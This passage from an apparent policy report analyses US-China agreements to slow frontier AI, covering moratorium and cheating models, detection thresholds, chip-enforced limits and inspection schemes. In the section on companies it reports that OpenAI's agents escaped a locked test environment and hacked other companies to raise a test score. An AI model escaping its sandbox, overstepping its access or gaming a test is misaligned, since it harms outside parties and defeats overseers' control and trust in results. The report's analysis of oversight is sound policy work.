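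It is unclear how much of this success came from sharing, because American security guarantees also discouraged some allies from building weapons. Some studies have found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons program less likely.

The comparison fits smaller countries better than it fits China, one of the five states the treaty allowed to keep nuclear weapons. Under Stafford and Trager's bargain, China would let the United States reach the breakthrough first. The bargain would not slow American development at all, whereas the reference agreement binds both sides. The bargain also works best when the breakthrough is far off, but forecasts like Brundage's would put it close.

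A smaller exchange may be easier to arrange. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the two countries share ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. The United States has more experience in this research. Stafford and Trager say a leader can share knowledge of how to operate a technology safely, but testing methods alone would hardly be enough to persuade a laggard to give up the race.

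### When a moratorium would suit both sides

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* asks when two states would each choose to pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest, with no payment. A state that pauses takes every precaution. A state that races gains 0.15 in performance but accepts a 15 percent chance that its system escapes control if it wins. The model has four variables:

- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead.
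- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is how bad losing control would be, as a multiple of the value of a safe win.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how often the side that is behind wins anyway.

Let p be the rival's chance of winning if both sides pause or both race. A state whose rival pauses will pause too if

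C ≥ W(1 − e^−B)p / (1 − s) − 1

Here s is 0.85, the chance that a racing winner keeps control, and B is (1 − s)/σ. If the rival races, the state will pause only if

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)p / (1 − s) − 1

With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, these formulas give the following stable outcomes for different values of C:

| Leader's gap | Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Both race | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
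|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73 percent | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88 percent | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 95 percent | Never | Never | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

The leader usually needs less persuading than the laggard, which is likely to lose if both are careful and so has more to gain from cutting corners. With a gap of 0.2 between them, the leader will pause if the laggard does, whatever the value of C, the harm from losing control. The laggard will match a pause by the leader only if C is at least 3.6.

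Verification helps most where it is stable for both sides to pause and also stable for both to race, since each side would pause if it were sure the other was pausing. Where the leader pauses and the laggard races, a verifier would only confirm that the laggard is racing. Getting the laggard to stop would take a penalty or a payment.

Less rivalry and more uncertainty both make a pause easier. With a gap of 0.2, the laggard's threshold falls from 3.6 to 2.2 if W is 0.7, or to 1.6 if σ is 0.2. The perceived danger matters even more. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, a laggard that believed racing carried a 15 percent risk would join a pausing leader at any gap if C was about 4.2. With Gan's illustrative 75 percent risk, a C of about 0.3 would be enough.

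### What the moratorium model leaves out

The model's biggest weakness is its assumption that when both sides pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with the same odds as before and no danger. A real ban would stop both from building it. At a gap of 0.2, the leader would give up an 88 percent chance of winning and the laggard would escape an 88 percent chance of losing, so the leader might well become the reluctant side.

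The model also assumes that both sides know the size of the gap, agree on how bad a loss of control would be, and choose only once, and that the race ends when somebody wins. The paper suggests that uncertainty about the gap would make a moratorium easier, but it bases this on the 2013 race model, which later work has qualified.

The paper cites open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the founding of national AI safety institutes as evidence that governments are becoming more worried. Much of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump resisted new curbs in September 2026, saying he wanted to preserve American leadership.

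The two governments' public positions are the reverse of what the model predicts. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at their November meeting in Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Trump may consider the danger small, or he may expect the United States to lose its lead in a real pause. Xi has called for coordination without having to show that China would stop.

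### What the two governments have agreed

China announced AI talks as a formal result of the leaders' May 2026 summit in Beijing, but Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*. On September 20 Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. The proposal left out U.S. chip export controls, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

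China's commerce ministry said that the first AI dialogue was part of that month's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that week both governments announced the incident channel and another exchange, to be held in or before November. Even their accounts of this modest agreement differ. Berkowitz reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But the Chinese State Council's version still calls it AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

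China has called its dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Tsinghua CISS, a university research center in Beijing, sees the two countries beginning to agree that AI safety is important. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned that their interests would not always coincide. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

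Both sides could accept these steps because the steps require little of either. Whoever sends an alert decides what to put in it, and neither side has to admit inspectors or give up any computing power. The negotiators also left out chip controls, which let them avoid the question of how much of its lead the United States would keep. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders left that dispute unresolved in November.

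### The gap in computing power

China seems to be much further behind in computing power than in the quality of its models. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing two sites does not measure the gap between two countries, but it suggests why the United States might dislike a cap on computation, since the side with more chips would have to keep more of them out of large training runs.

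The same gap could make China wary of inspectors who count chips, since a count would confirm its weakness. But if outsiders can already estimate the size of its data centers, China has less to lose from a count than a country that has kept its weakness secret.

Export controls also give the United States a way to slow China without slowing itself, which makes an agreement less attractive. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said Washington's latest chip controls would test the two countries' improved relations. The controls could widen the gap until the United States no longer sees China as a rival worth bargaining with, or they could fail and leave China too close behind to accept second place.

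### A joint study of verification

Researchers from China and the West have begun to work on verification that both sides might accept. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and consider how the two countries could develop methods that both would trust.

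They describe this as preparing for more capable systems, which may require more ambitious measures. They caution that some of the methods are more mature than others, and that finding acceptable arrangements will require more research and help from public authorities and industry.

A government could support research on verification without revealing its own strength or promising to sign anything, so the leader and the laggard can both agree to it more easily than to inspections. The research would remove one common excuse for refusing to discuss terms, which is that nobody knows how to check them, but it would not settle who gives up what.

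### What companies would gain and lose

Companies have their own reasons for wanting or refusing a slowdown. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later said that developers might have to pace themselves to give society time to adapt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. A company that slows alone loses customers to its rivals but still faces the dangers they create.

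*Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Amodei was among its 1,134 original signatories, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The statement asks the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if slowing it ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). People from the leading company and its rivals could sign because the statement does not specify when to slow down or who would keep the lead.

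The chief executives who endorsed a slower pace in September went further, but Amodei's limit is the American lead over China, which would not allow a long pause if it is about seven months. A pause that used up the lead would bring the two countries level. In the moratorium model, whether each side can be sure that the other has stopped affects the outcome most when the two are level.

Competing companies face a legal obstacle that states don't. Agreements between competitors to restrict what they produce are suspect under American antitrust law because they usually harm customers. On September 18, six days after the executives' statements, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the executives' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported that month.

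Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Verification could make the legal problem better or worse. If rivals signed a contract to stop training and had an intermediary report to each of them, the contract would be much clearer evidence of an agreement than a few public statements. Each company would be legally safer making its own promise and letting an evaluator such as METR check it. But a company that slows alone risks falling behind its rivals, and a promise to stop only if rivals stop starts to look like an agreement again.

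Companies could instead ask the government to impose the same cap on all of them. American law generally protects competitors who lobby together for regulation, and obeying a legal limit is not a conspiracy. The intermediary could then report to the regulator, so no company would have to show its training runs to a rival. But a national cap would bind only companies within the country's jurisdiction.

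## What still tempts a party to cheat under a verified agreement

After the leader and the laggard sign the reference agreement, either could still start an undeclared training run and hope that the intermediary checking compliance misses it. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on how much the party would gain, how likely the intermediary is to notice in time, and how the other side would respond.

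### How likely detection has to be

Let C be what compliance is worth to a party, T what undetected cheating is worth, and R what a return to the race is worth. If the intermediary detects cheating with probability d, and the other side then resumes the race, cheating is worth dR + (1 − d)T on average. The party does at least as well by complying if

d ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

If complying is worth 6 to a party, cheating undetected is worth 10, and returning to the race after being caught is worth 3, the intermediary must detect cheating with a probability of at least 4/7, or about 57 percent, to deter it. If undetected cheating is worth 20, the probability must be at least 14/17, or about 82 percent.

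| Case | C | T | R | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 10 | 3 | 57 percent |
| Cheating pays more | 6 | 20 | 3 | 82 percent |
| The agreement barely beats the race | 4 | 10 | 3 | 86 percent |
| The agreement pays more | 8 | 10 | 3 | 29 percent |
| Detection also brings a heavy penalty | 6 | 10 | 0 | 40 percent |

Raising the value of compliance from 6 to 8 halves the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. Sharing some technology with the most tempted party might therefore deter cheating as much as a large improvement in inspections would.

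A party that cheated when the chance of detection was at the 57 percent threshold would still get away with it 43 percent of the time. Neither side knows exactly how much its rival would value winning, so a cautious government will want a margin above the threshold.

### Detecting a violation before it pays off

The probability d includes only detection that comes in time. If the intermediary finds an undeclared run after the cheater has a model that secures its lead, the cheater keeps its gain.

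If the intermediary is equally likely to notice a secret run in any month and takes 12 months on average, it has only a 22 percent chance of noticing a run that benefits the cheating party after three months before that benefit arrives. To reach the 57 percent threshold, it would have to cut its average time to about three and a half months. To reach 82 percent, it would have to cut it to less than two months.

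*Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that parties can typically speed up detection by checking declarations more often, at a roughly proportional cost. If governments need days to ask for clarification and decide what to do, detecting a violation a few hours sooner makes little difference.

### What happens after detection

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Fred Iklé, who later ran the US arms control agency, argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if the violator expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He developed the point in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" A state may cheat even when detection is very likely if it thinks it can discourage, evade or absorb the reaction.

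If the injured side responds to only half of the violations the intermediary reports, even perfect detection would not deter cheating in the starting case. The cheater would face consequences 50 percent of the time, and the threshold for deterrence is 57 percent.

Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, explains that Iklé considered two kinds of military response to a violation. The injured state can restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or it can go further and punish the violator. Iklé thought restoration was a weak deterrent because a cheater might end up ahead and would otherwise be no worse off than if it had never signed. In the table, restoration leaves the cheater with 3. That is a serious loss if compliance was worth 6 but a small one if it was worth 4, so Iklé's objection is strongest in the second case.

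The threat of punishment reduces how much detection is needed to deter cheating, but the injured state has to be willing to carry it out. Iklé wrote that this state must accept a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defense and risking a sharper arms race. It may also not want to endanger its other policies over a violation that has already succeeded.

Other countries may not help punish a violator. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states in Iraq's, because those violations did not threaten them. A plan to punish an AI violator by cutting off its chips would depend on cooperation from Taiwan, home to the main manufacturer of advanced chips, and the Netherlands, home to the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines.

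### Why a pause becomes harder to sustain

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan combines detection, timing and response in one game:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, measured in expected findings per month once a party is cheating. If the laggard refuses, both race.
2. If the laggard accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance.
3. Each side then chooses whether to pause or to advance secretly.
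4. If one side advances alone and a finding arrives in time, the other chooses whether to restart its own development or keep waiting.

In the main example, compliance is worth 2.5 before the cost of monitoring, undetected cheating is worth 3.2, and a race is worth 1. A side that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6. The formula above gives a detection threshold of 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 percent.

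If a cheating party's rival has w months to respond, the chance of a finding in that time is 1 − e^(−mw). The threshold can therefore be written as

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)]

In the example, ξ is about 0.383. With 12 months to respond, the two sides need 0.032 findings per month, or one every 31 months on average.

Each side will accept monitoring only if the burden is no greater than its gain from the agreement. If each unit of m lowers a party's payoff by η, the highest m it will accept is (C − R) / η. Gan sets η at 27, which gives a limit of 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 findings per month. At that limit, monitoring deters cheating only if the other side has at least 6.9 months to respond.

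Both countries keep adding chips during a pause, so the later the laggard starts a secret program, the more computing power it has and the less time it needs to catch up with the paused leader. The visible gap between their models does not change in the meantime.

| Months into the pause | Months the laggard needs to catch up | Findings per month needed | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
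|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1, so by month 24 both sides would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. They could sustain the agreement until month 18.9 at the latest. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this limit to month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. The limit would fall to month 10.9 if either the leader needed two months to restart after a finding or computing power doubled every three months instead of every six.

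If the laggard matched the leader's safety research and the intermediary verified this, compliance would be safer and worth more, so the parties could extend the agreement to month 25.5. They could also limit how many chips each side adds, though *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that rules on making and acquiring chips would be costly.

Closely matched rivals have less time to detect cheating. A laggard that was six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months by cheating. The two could not sustain an agreement at Gan's baseline cost of monitoring, but could start one at half that cost. If they were exactly level, a cheater would pull ahead at once, so no amount of monitoring would deter it unless it needed a longer lead to gain a decisive advantage. Assurance that the other side has stopped is therefore hardest for level rivals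 to get in Gan's model, although it mattered most to them in the moratorium model described earlier.

If racing is dangerous enough, the threat to resume it may not be credible. In the main example, the leader prefers restarting, worth 1, to waiting, worth 0.6. But Gan also tries the underlying scenario's risks, where a race between the two countries has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the laggard get ahead than restart, so its threat doesn't deter cheating. After about six months of safety research during the pause, a race is survivable enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement lasts only until month 10.4. In the lower-risk scenario, where full-speed development has a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible immediately, but the agreement is worth less, so it fails almost at once.

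Gan chose the values and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The cost of monitoring includes only resources, not the exposure of secrets that concerns Coe and Vaynman. Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is valuable in itself. In the scenario, a laggard that cheats from the start overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. The reason the agreement weakens applies more generally, whenever a growing stock of chips lets a cheater move faster.

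### Leaving openly

Better monitoring does not deter a party from leaving openly, because that party is not hiding anything. A party leaves if racing from its current position is worth more than compliance. In the starting case, racing is worth 3 and compliance 6, so nobody leaves. That could change if one side accumulated many more chips during a pause or privately discovered a better training method.

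A party that cheats secretly gets a head start on its rival but risks punishment. A party that withdraws openly may avoid punishment if the agreement allows withdrawal, but its rival can restart at once. Faster detection shortens the cheater's head start and so makes secret cheating less attractive than open withdrawal, but a party may still prefer withdrawal to compliance.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* tries to prevent states from leaving the agreement in order to race toward superintelligence. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Other states could still sabotage or attack its superintelligence projects after it left. But a state that left in order to race would have no reason to surrender its chips, so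 these terms would depend on other states' willingness to enforce them. The paper acknowledges that North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and that sanctions did not stop its weapons program.

Stronger measures include switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chip clusters. These would make leaving the agreement less valuable, but a country that kept its promises would still have to trust its rival not to use the switch.

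### When the chips enforce the limit

In *Part III* of their study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), Aarne and Petrie (2025) compare verification alone with limits that the chips enforce. A FlexHEG is a secure processor attached to an AI chip. It can prove what the chip has done or stop the chip from doing something the parties have banned. If the chips enforced the limits, no party could change the rules alone, because the chips would accept only updates signed by all or most of the parties.

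The model assigns a value of 1 to keeping the agreement, 1.5 to winning a race safely, and 0 to losing or to a catastrophe. A race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the first side to break the agreement has a probability p of winning when there is no catastrophe, cheating has an expected value of 1.5 × 0.9 × p. This exceeds the value of keeping the agreement only if p is above about 74 percent.

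If winning is worth 2, a side needs only a 56 percent chance of winning for cheating to be worthwhile. If winning is worth the original 1.5, a catastrophe risk above one third would make cheating unattractive even to a side sure of winning. The study prints a different formula for this risk threshold, but that formula does not follow from the study's own inequality. Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes cheating look somewhat less attractive than it would be to most governments.

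Under verification alone, each side can drop its limits as soon as it learns that the other has cheated. This should keep the cheater's chance of winning close to one half. But both sides would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips, so the agreement could collapse into a sudden and especially dangerous race. Aarne and Petrie note that this extra danger could discourage cheating. By Gan's reasoning, the danger could also make the side that was cheated less willing to respond.

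Chips that enforce the limit would prevent a sudden exit. But if one side secretly found a way around the restrictions, its rival would still be bound by them and might need time to disable them. A successful bypass that gave the cheater a 90 percent chance of winning would be worth about 1.2, compared with 1 for complying. If failed attempts went unnoticed, even a small chance of success would make trying worthwhile, ignoring the cost of the attempt. But if every failed attempt led to an even race, trying would be worthwhile only if the bypass had more than about a 60 percent chance of working.

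Hardware limits still need inspectors who can detect tampering. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, provided it addressed the underlying risks and detection was quick. The exception is if a party could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules briefly, perhaps for hours, before anyone responded. They do not consider this very plausible at present.

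### Inspectors throughout the company

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes Whole-Lab Inspection, in which the United States and China would send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question staff, examine hardware, and read, but not change, the companies' messages, code, work logs and records of computer use.

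This could help detect violations that chip counts miss, such as banned research done in many small experiments. It would also make cheating harder to organize, because the people involved would have to keep it out of their ordinary messages and records.

Inspections could make compliance less valuable, especially for the leader, by exposing companies' secrets. AI Frontiers answers that these secrets already leak through staff moves, publications and espionage, so inspections would add little. If so, cheating is also less tempting, because a rival could steal the results of a secret project. But a government could run such a project in an isolated military facility that leaked much less than a company.

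If inspections leaked more information to the laggard, the leader would also have less time to respond. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the laggard learns from the leader lengthens the laggard's catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15, so inspections that sped up this learning would shorten it.

The inspectors would see only the sites they were allowed to enter, so the proposal also relies on chip manufacturers' records to reveal hidden projects. AI Frontiers suggests that if either country refused access, the other could restrict its chip supplies or disrupt its training runs with cyberattacks. The United States can already slow China through export controls, so its threat to cut off chips is probably more credible than China's.

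### Six layers of monitoring and their weakest point

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent kinds of monitoring. The three technical ones are security features built into AI chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

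Suppose each layer has a 30 percent chance of detecting a violation in time. If the layers fail independently, three of them detect it 66 percent of the time, which is enough to deter cheating in the starting case. All six detect it 88 percent of the time, which is enough even if undetected cheating is worth 20. As with repeated tests of a model, the gain disappears if the layers all fail for the same reason.

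A party that wants to cheat will also look for the method least likely to be detected. It could lie about a declared run, hide a run on a known cluster, or build a secret cluster. If the intermediary would detect either of the first two 90 percent of the time but a secret cluster only 30 percent of the time, the party will build a secret cluster. Extra monitoring of known data centers would then do almost nothing to deter cheating.

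Secret clusters are probably the weakest point. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The draft agreement bans runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that, by its figures, 1,000 of these chips would reach in about 11 days. A run barely above that limit might be worth little today, but as training methods improve, small hidden sites could produce more valuable models. That would increase the temptation to cheat without making the sites easier to find.

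Whistleblowers could help most in exposing large secret projects. If each of 100 people involved independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting the project in time, the chance of at least one report would be 63 percent. With 50 people, it would be 39 percent. A project that used AI agents in place of staff would have fewer people who could report it. The draft agreement's offer of asylum to whistleblowers and their families could make each person more likely to come forward.

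### When the alarm may be false

The detection formula assumes that the intermediary never accuses an honest party. If a false accusation with probability f also leads to a race, compliance is worth only C − f(C − R). The condition becomes

d ≥ [T − C + f(C − R)] / (T − R)

In the starting case, a 10 percent chance of a false alarm raises the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 57 to 61 percent. The greater danger is that a false alarm will end a working agreement between honest parties. If the chance of a false alarm is 10 percent each year, the chance of at least one in five years is 41 percent.

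False alarms also weaken the response to real violations. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival is cheating. The intermediary detects 80 percent of violations and wrongly accuses an honest party 10 percent of the time. After an alarm, the chance that the rival has cheated is still only about 30 percent, so the government may decide not to restart a dangerous race. If monitoring deterred all cheating, every alarm would be false, yet the rival would still have to believe that the government would respond to one.

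A second check can ease this problem. Suppose a follow-up inspection is right nine times in ten, and each side responds only when both checks indicate a violation. Each side will then respond to 72 percent of real violations, but will respond to an honest party only 1 percent of the time. These rates are still enough to deter cheating in the starting case.

A party might commit many small violations, each too ambiguous to justify ending the agreement. To deter this, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests escalating responses, from requests for clarification to focused investigations, more intrusive inspections, temporary shutdowns of suspect clusters and partial penalties. If each doubtful case carried some chance of a penalty, a party would gain less from repeated small violations.

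Investigating a suspected violation takes time, which a cheater can use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require a suspected party to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Once the governing council approved an inspection, the host country would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors. But the council would have to decide by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own territory unless another rule excluded the suspected party from the decision.

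### Doubtful verdicts as an excuse

A government that does not want to respond to a violation can dispute the evidence. Roberts writes that the Reagan administration failed to persuade many allies that the Soviet Union and its partners had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Some concluded they could not trust American evidence, though Roberts adds that arguing about evidence can be more convenient than joining in punishment. An independent intermediary might be more persuasive than a rival's intelligence agency, but an intermediary that reported only "not compliant" would give other governments no evidence to examine.

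A party that wants to leave the agreement can use the same doubt as an excuse. Suppose racing has become worth 6.5 to one side and compliance is still worth 6. If it would lose 1 in trade and reputation by leaving without cause, it stays. A doubtful verdict against its rival could let it claim a good reason and avoid that loss, so it would leave even if it believed the rival was honest. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations. A government that could not examine such a charge would find it hard to tell whether the accuser was responding to cheating or using the charge as a pretext to leave.

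The side that wants to leave could also keep making accusations until one produced an ambiguous result. The draft agreement's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country would restrict this tactic, but it would also restrict the search for secret clusters. The parties could instead agree that an ambiguous result justifies only a closer inspection or a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips. An accuser would then gain little from such a result, and an honest party could clear itself before the agreement collapsed.
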